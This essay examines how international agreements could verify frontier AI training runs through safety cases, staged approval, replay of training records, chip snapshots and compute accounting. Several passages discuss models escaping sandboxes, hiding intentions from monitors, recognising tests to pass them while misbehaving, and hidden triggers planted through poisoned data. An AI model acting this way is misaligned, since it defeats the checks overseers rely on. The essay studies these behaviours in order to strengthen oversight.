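A limit lets reviewers answer an easier question, whether a run resembles earlier ones in size and method. The example run would produce a model very similar to Llama 3 8B, which people have used since 2024, so reviewers could approve it with some confidence that it would hold no great surprises. They would have no such comparison for a run larger than any before it. Their judgement is therefore less reliable for these larger runs, which need it more, and MIRI proposes banning them.

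OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, instead proposes capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at whether people can still monitor the model, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

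Perplexity would reflect an improvement in the algorithm, which a FLOP count misses, but before training, perplexity can only be forecast. Doubling the example model's parameters would lower the forecast from 6.9 to 6.7, a change less than half as large as the gap between the two published formulas' forecasts. Pachocki accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published.

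### A safety case for the run

Reviewers could also judge how the developer will conduct the run and decide on the finished model later. For this they would need a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the term as applying to the deployment of a system, but the UK's AI Security Institute and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also apply it to training.

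*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world that the designer controls. For a training run, the boundary could enclose the chips, the sandbox, the monitoring software and the staff. The developer would have to show that nothing harmful was likely to cross it during the run. This claim is much narrower than saying the finished model would be safe for the public to use.

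The most detailed company proposal is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The technical part covers three kinds of safeguard:

- *Alignment training.* People and AI agents check the training tasks, so that the model doesn't earn rewards by cheating. Developers also track how often the model recognises a test and set levels at which this blocks the run. Automated graders may not see the model's written reasoning, since the model could then learn to hide its intentions from monitors.
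- *Containment.* Staff repeatedly attack the sandbox and the surrounding systems, using checkpoints from frontier runs, and repair the gaps they find. They keep records of what the agents did in storage that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring.* Software watches for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment.

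The second part concerns management. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), reports that someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors receive enough access to check the claims. The developer must also have a procedure ready for pausing every run that depends on the case if someone discovers a new problem that undermines it, such as a security hole.

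The final part covers serious incidents. Researchers would repeat parts of the training with changes to find out what caused the behaviour. The company would publish the results and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible.

These guidelines address the failures of 2026, and they would give international reviewers far more to examine than a FLOP estimate. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses money when a run stops. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the complexity of AI makes it hard for them to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

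Another state would also want to know whether the developer was following the safety case. Scher and Thiergart discuss this question in an appendix and name verification of training under a safety case as a priority for further research. Their main report describes some of what this verification would require. If a safety case covers how a model is used, verifiers would need to know about and monitor every running copy, which is easier if strong security keeps the weights inside one data centre. Verifiers who rely on test results also need assurance that the developer tested the right model. Protected areas on some chips could help by running only code that both sides have approved, although existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state.

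Some claims in a safety case would be fairly easy to check. If a developer said that its monitoring software missed fewer than 1 per cent of escape attempts, inspectors could stage 300 attempts. If the software caught every one, the inspectors could be 95 per cent confident in the figure, at least for the kinds of escape they had thought of. To check that the model had no internet access, they could have their own engineers attack the network. They could do little to check a claim that the model had no wish to escape, because there is no accepted test for that.

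Westover thinks this gap is fatal for now. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong commercial pressure, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He is writing about cases for deployment, so only part of his objection applies to a case limited to containing a training run, though more of it applies as models get better at finding holes in sandboxes. Instead, he proposes immediate limits on the use of AI in AI research and, if possible, an international ban.

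### Approval in stages

A technical body could approve a run in stages, releasing part of the computing power, testing a checkpoint, and releasing more if the results were acceptable. Company policies have long included some of these steps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes evaluations before deployment, during training and afterwards, with conditions for halting development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also staged its work in August 2026, keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs and tests produced evidence about the model's behaviour.

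For the example run, the technical body might require a test each time the total computing used doubled. The perplexities below come from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. A real checkpoint would usually score a little worse, because much of the final improvement comes when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run.

| Part of run completed | Tokens | Computing used (FLOP) | Day | Forecast perplexity |
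|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 1.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3 | 7.4 |
| One quarter | 3.75 trillion | 2.25 × 10²³ | 6 | 7.2 |
| One half | 7.5 trillion | 4.5 × 10²³ | 13 | 7.1 |
| All | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²³ | 26 | 6.9 |

At each checkpoint, the testers would compare the model's perplexity with the forecast and then test for dangerous abilities. The checkpoint only continues text, so before testing its abilities they would have to train a copy of it to follow instructions. Training on ten billion tokens of examples would take about 25 minutes on the same chips. If they skipped this step, they would underestimate what a user could get the model to do.

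Suppose each of the three intermediate tests took three days. If the chips stood idle during the tests, the run would last 35 days instead of 26, and the delay would add about $440,000 at $2 per chip-hour, or a third of the cost of the run. If training continued, the developer would have used 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP and be almost halfway to the next test by the time the results of the day 6 test arrived. The agreement could allow training to continue on condition that the developer deleted the later checkpoints if the model failed a test.

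For a model this small, the most useful stopping point would probably be the end of pre-training, before the model first received tools. If the developer then planned 9 × 10²² FLOP of reinforcement learning, the technical body could allow a tenth of it, about six hours of work, in a sandbox with no network connection. Inspectors would review the records before allowing the rest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence on a larger scale, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

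Staged approval makes the reviewers' task easier, because they need to predict only what the next portion of training will do. But small samples miss rare behaviour. If a model tries to escape once in every 100,000 attempts at a task, a test of 3,000 attempts has only a 3 per cent chance of revealing it. In a reinforcement learning run with ten million attempts, the model would then try to escape about 100 times.

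### Models that recognise tests

Tests are also less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability. Given one record of a test and one of ordinary use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for the human comparison group. Models have improved a great deal since, and the newest are probably better at this.

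Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks, recognises 80 per cent of tests as tests, and never misbehaves in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in 0.4 per cent of tests. If the limit were 1 per cent, the model would pass even though it misbehaves in real tasks at twice the permitted rate.

Testing several checkpoints could help to expose a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test, since an early checkpoint may be too weak to do so. If misbehaviour fell from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent between two checkpoints while the model increasingly mentioned tests in its reasoning, inspectors should suspect that it had learned to recognise them. This method works only while the model writes out its reasoning. That is one reason to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, and why OpenAI wants its first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor a model.

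Tests based on real work are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI built evaluations from its long-running model's misbehaviour during internal use, and found that improvements on them led to safer behaviour when staff used the model again. It could build these evaluations only because the model had already misbehaved.

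## Checking training records against the approved plan

After a run, the developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the code, settings, data order and checkpoints someone else would need to repeat the run. A verifier then has to check whether the transcript describes how the developer actually made the model, and whether the run it describes is the one the reviewers approved.

A transcript can pass one comparison and fail the other. Suppose the prediction error in the example run jumps on day 9, and the engineers skip 200 batches of text and halve the learning rate to bring it back down. If they record both steps, their transcript is true but doesn't match the plan, unless the plan permitted such repairs. Suppose another developer secretly adds virology papers and hands over a transcript that lists only the approved text. That transcript matches the plan but is false. A verifier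 who only compared transcripts with plans would flag the honestly recorded repairs but miss the added virology papers.

### From commitment to replay

Before the training run, the developer commits to the approved plan by using a hash function such as SHA-256 to make a 32-byte fingerprint of each file. Changing one letter of a file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The developer gives the verifier the fingerprints but keeps the files. If a file is short, someone with its fingerprint could discover a secret learning rate by hashing every plausible value, so the developer adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveals the number later.

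The example dataset might contain 15 billion documents, whose fingerprints would fill 480 gigabytes. To avoid sending them all, the developer hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove later that a document was in the dataset, the developer supplies the document and 34 other fingerprints, which total about a kilobyte, and the verifier recalculates the final fingerprint. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses such commitments in its experiments, publishing fingerprints of the dataset, starting weights and settings for each run.

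During training, the developer stores checkpoints. To resume the run, a checkpoint needs both the weights and the running averages that the optimiser keeps for every weight. In the example model, the weights take up 20 gigabytes and a full checkpoint about 120 gigabytes. A thousand checkpoints fill about 120 terabytes, twice the size of the training data. The developer fingerprints each checkpoint as soon as it is saved and sends the fingerprint to the verifier, so it can't change the file afterwards undetected.

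No one chooses which parts of the run to check until the last fingerprint has arrived. If the developer knew the choice earlier, it could cheat only in the parts that would not be checked. To make this choice, two rival states could each commit to a random number, then reveal both numbers and add them, so that neither state controlled the result.

The verifier then replays the chosen segments. It loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, trains on the recorded batches, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two will rarely be identical, so it accepts any difference within a set tolerance. *SciCheck* (2026) explains why this works only for short stretches. Two runs that start from different random weights end in different models even when both are done honestly, but repeating a few steps from the same checkpoint on the same batches gives almost the same result each time.

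According to Scher and Thiergart, partial replay can verify practically every property of a run, including the architecture, the settings and the data. It can also settle both comparisons at once if the verifier replays a segment with the approved files instead of the ones in the transcript. If the replay reproduces the recorded checkpoint, the segment was run as planned and recorded truthfully. If it doesn't, the verifier can try again with the files in the transcript. A match then suggests that the run departed from the plan but was recorded honestly, while a mismatch suggests that the record is false.

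### Connecting the transcript to the chips

A developer could hand over a perfect transcript of one run and say nothing about another. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to force an account of whatever the chips had actually been doing. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) His framework works as follows:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, starting from the few factories that can make them.
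2. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The chip keeps a fingerprint of the copy that the owner can't alter.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
4. For every fingerprint, the owner must supply the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
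5. The verifier tests the transcript, partly by replay, and then checks whether the run broke any rule.

One chip holds only a fragment of a large model, but the fragment contains millions or billions of numbers, which the training data and settings almost completely determine. An owner therefore has no realistic chance of inventing a run that matches the fragment. The verifier can't tell whether a fragment came from a large run or a small one, so the owner has to keep transcripts for small runs too.

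Shavit suggests about one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, the 1,024 chips in the example run would save roughly 2,700 snapshots in 26 days, and each chip would have a 93 per cent chance of holding at least one.

Shavit also calculated how many chips the inspectors would need to examine. For a run spread over a year, his formula reduces to:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qr)

Here n is the number of chip inspections a year, p is the desired probability of catching the run, q is the share of the owner's chips that the run must occupy, and r is the probability that a chip saved a snapshot during the monitoring period. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, r is 95 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP), inspectors would need to make 243 inspections a year if the owner had 1,000 H100s, and about 24,300 if it had 100,000.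 Bigger runs are easier to find because they occupy more chips. If the owner of 100,000 H100s carried out a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 inspections a year would be enough for the same chance of catching it.

These figures apply to runs of at least twice the stated size, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run would not yet prove a violation. To catch a run by the time it reached MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to use half that number in the formula. An owner of 100,000 H100s would then need about 15,300 inspections a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this owner would need about 15 inspectors. Ten million H100s worldwide would need about 1,500. For runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover the world, assuming chips three times as fast as the H100. The IAEA had slightly more active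 inspectors than that in 2021, at 280. The low thresholds in MIRI's draft would make this kind of inspection much more expensive.

The developer doesn't have to show inspectors its data. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The developer brings its files to the cluster, which checks them against the fingerprints, reruns the chosen segments of training, and gives inspectors only the result.

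Much of the technology for checking training records against an approved plan has yet to be built. Scher and Thiergart estimate that logging weights on chips is one to five years away. Many chips already sold lack the security features that weight logging requires, and their built-in software can't reliably distinguish training a model from simulating the climate. Shavit also left unresolved how to make the training transcript hard to fake.

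### Testing a transcript cheaply

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses that problem. It builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let a developer prove that it had trained a model. The developer kept checkpoints, and the verifier replayed some of the steps between them. Other researchers soon found ways to fool the method. The 2023 paper keeps one of its low-compute checks and adds two more, and a verifier can apply all three to every segment.

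The developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a random seed, which it calculates from the fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit of one document would then reorder all the data. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, the developer very probably used the declared dataset.

The second check, from proof-of-learning, measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints. An unusually large move suggests that something unrecorded happened in that interval.

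The third relies on a model's short-term memory. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation as:

memorisation = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on the passage)

In an accurate training record, the biggest jump comes at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained the passage. A checkpoint that was not trained on the declared data doesn't show this jump.

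Their main experiments used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens in 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, at 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The memory effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

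| What the record concealed | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| The developer joined parts of two runs | A jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier data |
| The developer invented some checkpoints | No memory of the declared data |
| One segment had extra data (50% more of the same kind, or 5% more of another) | A jump in the weights, then replay; the memory test missed it |
| The developer skipped some declared data | The memory test, even when only a small share was missing |

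Testing 1 per cent of the data in each segment takes about 1.3 per cent of the computing used in the original training run, not counting any replay. For the example run, that is about eight hours on the same 1,024 chips.

The third row of the table suggests that if a developer swapped 5 per cent of its text for virology papers, a verifier could probably detect the change by replaying even one affected segment, though an observer outside the building could not. This extrapolates from work by Choi and colleagues, who added data rather than swapping it and used a model 80 times smaller than the one in the example.

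### How many segments to replay

The example run can be divided into 1,000 segments of 3,750 steps. Each segment covers 15 billion tokens and takes 37 minutes on the original chips. We assume that the developer altered ten segments and that replaying an altered segment always exposes it.

If ten of 1,000 segments have been altered, the probability that a random selection of n segments misses all ten is approximately (1 − n/1,000)¹⁰. With 100 segments this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the verifier has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one altered segment. With 300 segments the chance is about 97 per cent.

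| Segments altered | 10 replayed (1% of cost) | 30 replayed (3%) | 100 replayed (10%) | 300 replayed (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | 40% | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 65% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

At $2 per chip-hour, 100 segments cost about $126,000 to replay and 300 cost $378,000. A trusted cluster of 128 H100s would take 20 days to replay 100 segments and two months to replay 300. The segments don't depend on one another, so a larger cluster could finish sooner.

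A 65 per cent chance of exposure might deter a government that expected serious consequences, but it would not reassure a rival that thought one hidden violation could be decisive. However, the verifier has better options than choosing segments at random.

The verifier could run the tests that need little computing on every segment and replay the segments they flag. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 1,000 segments were altered, and that the tests flag 30 per cent of altered segments and 2 per cent of unaltered ones. They would flag about 23 segments, with a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one altered segment. Replaying 300 segments at random would give the same chance but take 30 per cent of the original computing, while testing every segment and replaying the flagged ones would take about 3.6 per cent. A developer that knew the tests might learn to avoid them, so the verifier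 should still replay some segments at random.

Shorter segments also help. With 10,000 segments of 3.7 minutes each, a developer that altered the same 1 per cent of the run would have altered 100 segments. Replaying 300 at random would use 3 per cent of the original computing and have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered segment. The checkpoints would fill 1.2 petabytes, ten times as much as before. To save storage, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer rerun a chosen segment on its own cluster and save more closely spaced checkpoints for the verifier to examine. However, shorter segments give no advantage against a developer that changed just one batch in each of ten places, because only ten of the 10,000 segments would be false.

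*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the segment to a single step. Its software takes a fingerprint of the weights after every update, adds it to a signed record that nobody can edit without breaking the chain, and immediately replays a random 1 per cent of the updates. Storing every checkpoint would take an impractical amount of space, so the software makes each fingerprint by multiplying each table of weights by a few fixed vectors and hashing the much smaller result. An unrecorded change either shows up in the fingerprint or has to alter so many weights that a replay would be likely to expose it.

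The system was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, it increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. With a 19 per cent slowdown, the example run would take 31 days instead of 26.

However, the developer's own computers carry out these replays. The security of the fast version depends on the assumption that the developer cannot copy or alter a disguised program. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, which Liu and Sharma also built, but a treaty's verifiers would have to assume that an intelligence agency was trying to copy or alter the program. A verifier could ask for signed records from the chips of what they were running, or do the replays itself. The experiments used two GPUs at a time, so they don't show how the system would perform on a thousand.

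### Chips that give slightly different results

A verifier who faithfully repeats a segment of training can still get a different result, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048 because the format cannot represent 2,049. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. A chip adds thousands of numbers at once in an order that can vary between runs, and different types of chip divide the work differently. These small differences carry into the next training step and can grow.

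*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that fingerprints are useless for comparing a trained model with an honest repetition of its training, because they would differ even if nobody had cheated. It proposes that verifiers require identical fingerprints only for the stages that repeat exactly, such as preparing the data, and use other methods for the training steps.

One solution is to make training exactly repeatable. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They trained at a higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded which way the developer had rounded in close cases so that the verifier could do the same. They got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip for models of up to 117 million parameters. Exact repetition leaves no tolerance for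 a cheat to exploit, but the extra precision slows training and the rounding records take a lot of storage.

The verifier can instead measure how much honest replays differ and accept anything within that range. Choi and colleagues calculate the error by dividing the distance between the recorded and replayed weights by the average distance each moved during the segment. If both moved about 50 units and ended 1 unit apart, the error is 0.02. The verifier has to set a limit high enough to accept honest developers but low enough to leave a cheat little room to steer the model.

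In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients (the corrections calculated from the error) rather than weights, because later stages of an update can shrink the traces of tampering in the weights. They also check the whole spread of differences, since a single average could hide a large change to a few weights. To set how much difference to allow, they replayed honest training on nine types of Nvidia chip and one from AMD. Their method is for post-training. They tested it on language and image models with up to 4 billion parameters, but most of the tests trained only a small part of the model.

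None of the five kinds of cheating tested succeeded, including one in which the attacker knew the limits and designed its changes to stay inside them. That attack got past three earlier methods, including that of Choi and colleagues, in at least one setting each. Checking added 14.3 per cent to the computing, less than a quarter of what exact repetition needed, and the evidence took up less than a thousandth of the space.

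These results are encouraging, but they cover intervals of up to 2,000 steps, about half the length of the example's segments. Su and colleagues also excluded attacks on the optimiser's stored averages, and assumed that providers pay a deposit and that losing it deters them. Losing a deposit would do little to deter a government that wanted a military advantage.

Even rare false alarms would cause trouble between states. Before Su and colleagues added a safety margin, their test wrongly flagged less than 0.5 per cent of honest intervals under fixed settings. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, a verifier who replayed 100 honest intervals would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With the margin, the average rate across changed settings was 0.055 per cent, which lowers that chance to about 5 per cent. An agreement should therefore require a second replay, preferably on the developer's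 own type of chip, before anyone makes an accusation.

### Forged transcripts

A successful replay shows that the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the developer actually took those steps. In the crudest forgery, a developer claims that its finished weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. Requiring the developer to generate the starting weights from a public formula and a short seed rules this out.

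More sophisticated forgeries choose or reorder data so that a false training record ends at the real weights. The forger needs to know those weights when it designs the data. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the data order depend on a fingerprint of the whole dataset. Baker and colleagues list further obstacles to forgery, such as requiring intermediate results to match, checking that the loss falls in line with scaling laws, and accounting for all the developer's chips so that none are free to produce a forgery.

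The developer could also use the training code to deceive the verifier. Baker and colleagues describe a program that appears to train a model but copies in weights that were calculated beforehand and hidden in the data. They suggest requiring the developer to split the code into three parts: one to make predictions, one to calculate corrections and one to update the weights. The verifier would run each part in isolation and could replace the part that calculates corrections with its own version.

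Nobody has proved that these defences are complete. Choi and colleagues call theirs an opening proposal, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination would be sufficient. Shavit thinks secrecy gives the verifier some advantage, because the developer has to commit to its transcript without knowing all the tests, just as states don't know all the IAEA's methods. The verifier could also keep the evidence and re-examine it when better tests appear.

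A treaty that requires developers to submit training plans in advance makes forgery much harder than it was in these studies. The reviewers would already hold fingerprints of the code, data and settings before training began. To hide a forbidden run, the developer would need a false record that used those exact files and still ended at the forbidden model's weights. It would probably be easier to carry out the approved run and train the forbidden model on secret chips.

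### Small changes to the data

Replay is good at finding large alterations but much worse at finding something as small as the 250 planted documents that can install a hidden trigger. Each segment of the example run covers 15 billion tokens, and a few extra pages among them might change the final weights by less than the tolerance. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't find such small additions or small direct edits to the weights.

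Checking individual steps gives a better chance of detection, because one planted document makes up a larger share of a single batch. Liu and Sharma detected false data almost every time once there was enough of it to poison a model effectively, but they spread it evenly through the run. If a developer put 250 documents into 250 different steps of the example run, a check of a random 1 per cent of steps would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would fit into one batch of 4 million tokens, and the check would then have only a 1 per cent chance of including that batch.

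The verifier could look for documents that were never on the approved list, but only in batches whose contents it can see and confirm. Replaying every step would remove this limit, but it would mean repeating the whole training run. To catch changes this small, an agreement would have to rely more on testing the finished model or on people inside the company who might report them.

### Reinforcement learning

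In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to that data beforehand. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning for this reason, and Shavit also left the case unsolved. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might instead check that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that helps forgery, but they don't report testing this.

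A partial check seems possible. Before the run, the developer would commit to the tasks, graders and training code. During the run, it would record every attempt, tool reply and score, and send the verifier a fingerprint of each round. The verifier could then ask four things about a chosen round.

Verifiers can use ordinary replay to check whether the recorded attempts and scores led to the recorded update, because once the attempts are recorded, they are training data like any other.

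To check that the model wrote the recorded attempts, the verifier can feed the text through the checkpoint and see whether the model would have produced each token, given the tokens before it and the recorded random numbers. Regenerating a whole attempt would work less well, because one rounding difference could change a word and then all the text after it. Researchers are developing similar checks for models in ordinary use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting about verifying AI development, describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that deals with this unpredictability.

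A verifier can check scores by rerunning the grader if it is a program that tests computer code, but not if it is a person. Rerunning a model grader raises the same numerical problems.

The verifier needs to check that the model's tools really gave the recorded replies, because a dishonest developer could put forbidden material into the replies and train on it. If the model worked in a sealed environment with fixed software, the verifier can restore the environment and issue the same commands. If the model searched the web, the pages may have changed. The verifier would then have to rely on the developer's recording of the reply, or on a copy made by an independent device at the network connection.

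Storing the records would not be the main obstacle. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters goes through a run of 9 × 10²² FLOP that trains on a quarter of the model's attempts. By the usual formulas, the model would generate about 2.6 trillion tokens, which fit into 10 terabytes. Records of tool use could be much larger, especially if they included complete copies of the environments.

None of the experiments described above replayed a reinforcement learning run. This is a serious gap, because much of a model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning. Until someone closes it, an agreement could limit covered reinforcement learning to sealed environments and automatic graders. That would make verification easier, but developers would object that models trained this way are worse at real work.

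### Proofs that don't need a replay

A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that its model came from the approved code and data while keeping both secret. The verifier could check the proof on an ordinary computer, without a trusted cluster, sampling or a tolerance.

The difficulty is the time needed to compute the proof. Liu and Sharma cite a system called zkDL, which takes less than a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million parameters and batches of only 64 items. The model in the example has a thousand times as many parameters. If the time grew in proportion to both the parameters and the batch, 1,024 machines as fast as the one used to test zkDL would need up to 17 hours to prove a training step that takes 0.6 seconds to run.

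*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes another system, Kaizen, which combines the proofs of successive training steps into one. Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per step for a model of the same size. The verifier could check the combined proof in about 130 milliseconds, however long the training had been.

This overhead may shrink. According to the workshop report, proofs for ordinary use of a model were once many orders of magnitude slower than the use itself, but researchers have been reducing the difference for two years. The report adds that real-time proofs for the most advanced models are becoming plausible, and that two research groups discussed proving the amount of computing used in training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) makes a stronger claim in its title.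 But a method whose overhead has been measured at 10 million parameters is still far from covering even the example run, so an agreement signed in the next few years would probably have to rely on replay.

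## Evidence from chips, networks and inspectors

Replaying parts of a run can show that the developer carried out the approved plan, but not that it did nothing else. The developer in the example might have trained a forbidden model on the same 1,024 chips during its spare hours, or on chips in another building, without changing the transcript of the approved run.

Completeness is the assurance that every covered run was declared. Baker and colleagues divide it into two claims: that no large undeclared work was done in the known data centres, and that no large clusters are hidden elsewhere. A verifier needs evidence for both, because a cheat will choose whichever route is easier. Even perfect records from every known data centre would give little assurance if a state could easily hide a thousand chips in a warehouse.

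### Accounting for chip time

To check a known data centre, a verifier can add up the hours its chips were running and subtract the hours needed for declared work. The example run used about 630,000 chip-hours. If the verifier can explain 95 per cent of them, the remaining 5 per cent could have supplied about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, more than four times the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft. That is enough to train a model with 2.5 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, or to give the approved model 750 billion tokens of unreviewed post-training. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²² FLOP, the verifier's accounting would have to be accurate to within about 1.1 per cent.

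It is easy to measure how long a chip was switched on, but much harder to measure how much work it did. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the task and the code. They describe three ways to estimate it, using sensors such as power meters attached to the servers.

The simplest is to assume that the developer's code was as efficient as possible:

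chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

At the planned 40 per cent utilisation, the example run accounts for all 630,000 chip-hours. But if the engineers had secretly reached 45 per cent, the approved run would have needed only 561,000, and the remaining 70,000 would have supplied another 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The verifier could assume 45 per cent to be safe, but an honest developer that only managed 40 would then be unable to account for 11 per cent of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such a developer technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, although this would give engineering knowledge to a possible rival.

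The verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but recomputation, the memory-saving trick, can raise the example run from 9 × 10²³ operations to 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the verifier doesn't allow for recomputation, an honest developer that uses it will seem to have done a third more work than it declared. If the verifier does allow for it, a developer that doesn't use it can hide 3 × 10²³ operations. Replaying the declared code would show how much that code recomputes, but this helps only if the developer ran the same code throughout.

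The last method compares patterns of power use. In each 0.6-second step of the example run, power use rises while the chips calculate and dips while they wait for one another's results. The verifier could record this pattern during a replay on trusted chips and look for hours in the data centre's records that don't match it. Baker and colleagues recommend testing whether a cheat could fit the declared work into fewer hours and still produce the expected pattern.

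None of these methods looks accurate to 1.1 per cent. When Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, presumably because of the temperature. The same percentage error hides more computation at a larger site. At 40 per cent utilisation, a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs 10²² operations (the reporting line) in about four minutes and 10²⁴ (MIRI's ban threshold) in seven hours. An error of 1 per cent in its monthly compute accounts could conceal one run at the ban threshold or a hundred at the reporting line.

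The IAEA has a similar difficulty with nuclear material. The Rokkasho plant was designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The agency therefore supplements its material accounting with cameras, seals and inspectors, and an AI agreement would have to do the same.

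Baker and colleagues considered much larger runs than those in MIRI's reviewed band. They define large-scale computing as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the threshold at which MIRI would ban training altogether. They don't claim their methods would detect smaller runs, and they warn that small-scale uses of a model could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error.

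### Looking for undeclared chips

Verification in Scher and colleagues' draft depends on knowing where the AI chips are. Inspectors can test a register of chips by sampling it. If a country has registered a million H100s and secretly moves 1,024 of them to another site, inspectors who look for 2,900 chips chosen at random from the register have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. At the rate Shavit assumes, checking that many chips would take three inspectors a year. The country might fill the gaps with fakes or move chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, so the chips would need serial numbers that are hard to copy, and inspectors would have to visit several sites on the same day.

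Sampling a register cannot detect chips that were never entered in it. Inspectors could follow a random sample of new chips from the factory to destruction. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace because some have passed through several owners, and smugglers have taken others into countries the exporter was trying to keep them out of.

Satellites can help find large sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 130 megawatts for its servers alone, and its substation and cooling equipment are hard to disguise, especially from infrared cameras. The example cluster needs only 1.3 megawatts and would fit inside an ordinary factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to other evidence, since a state could build underground or underwater. However, unusual construction would involve more contractors, any of whom might reveal the site.

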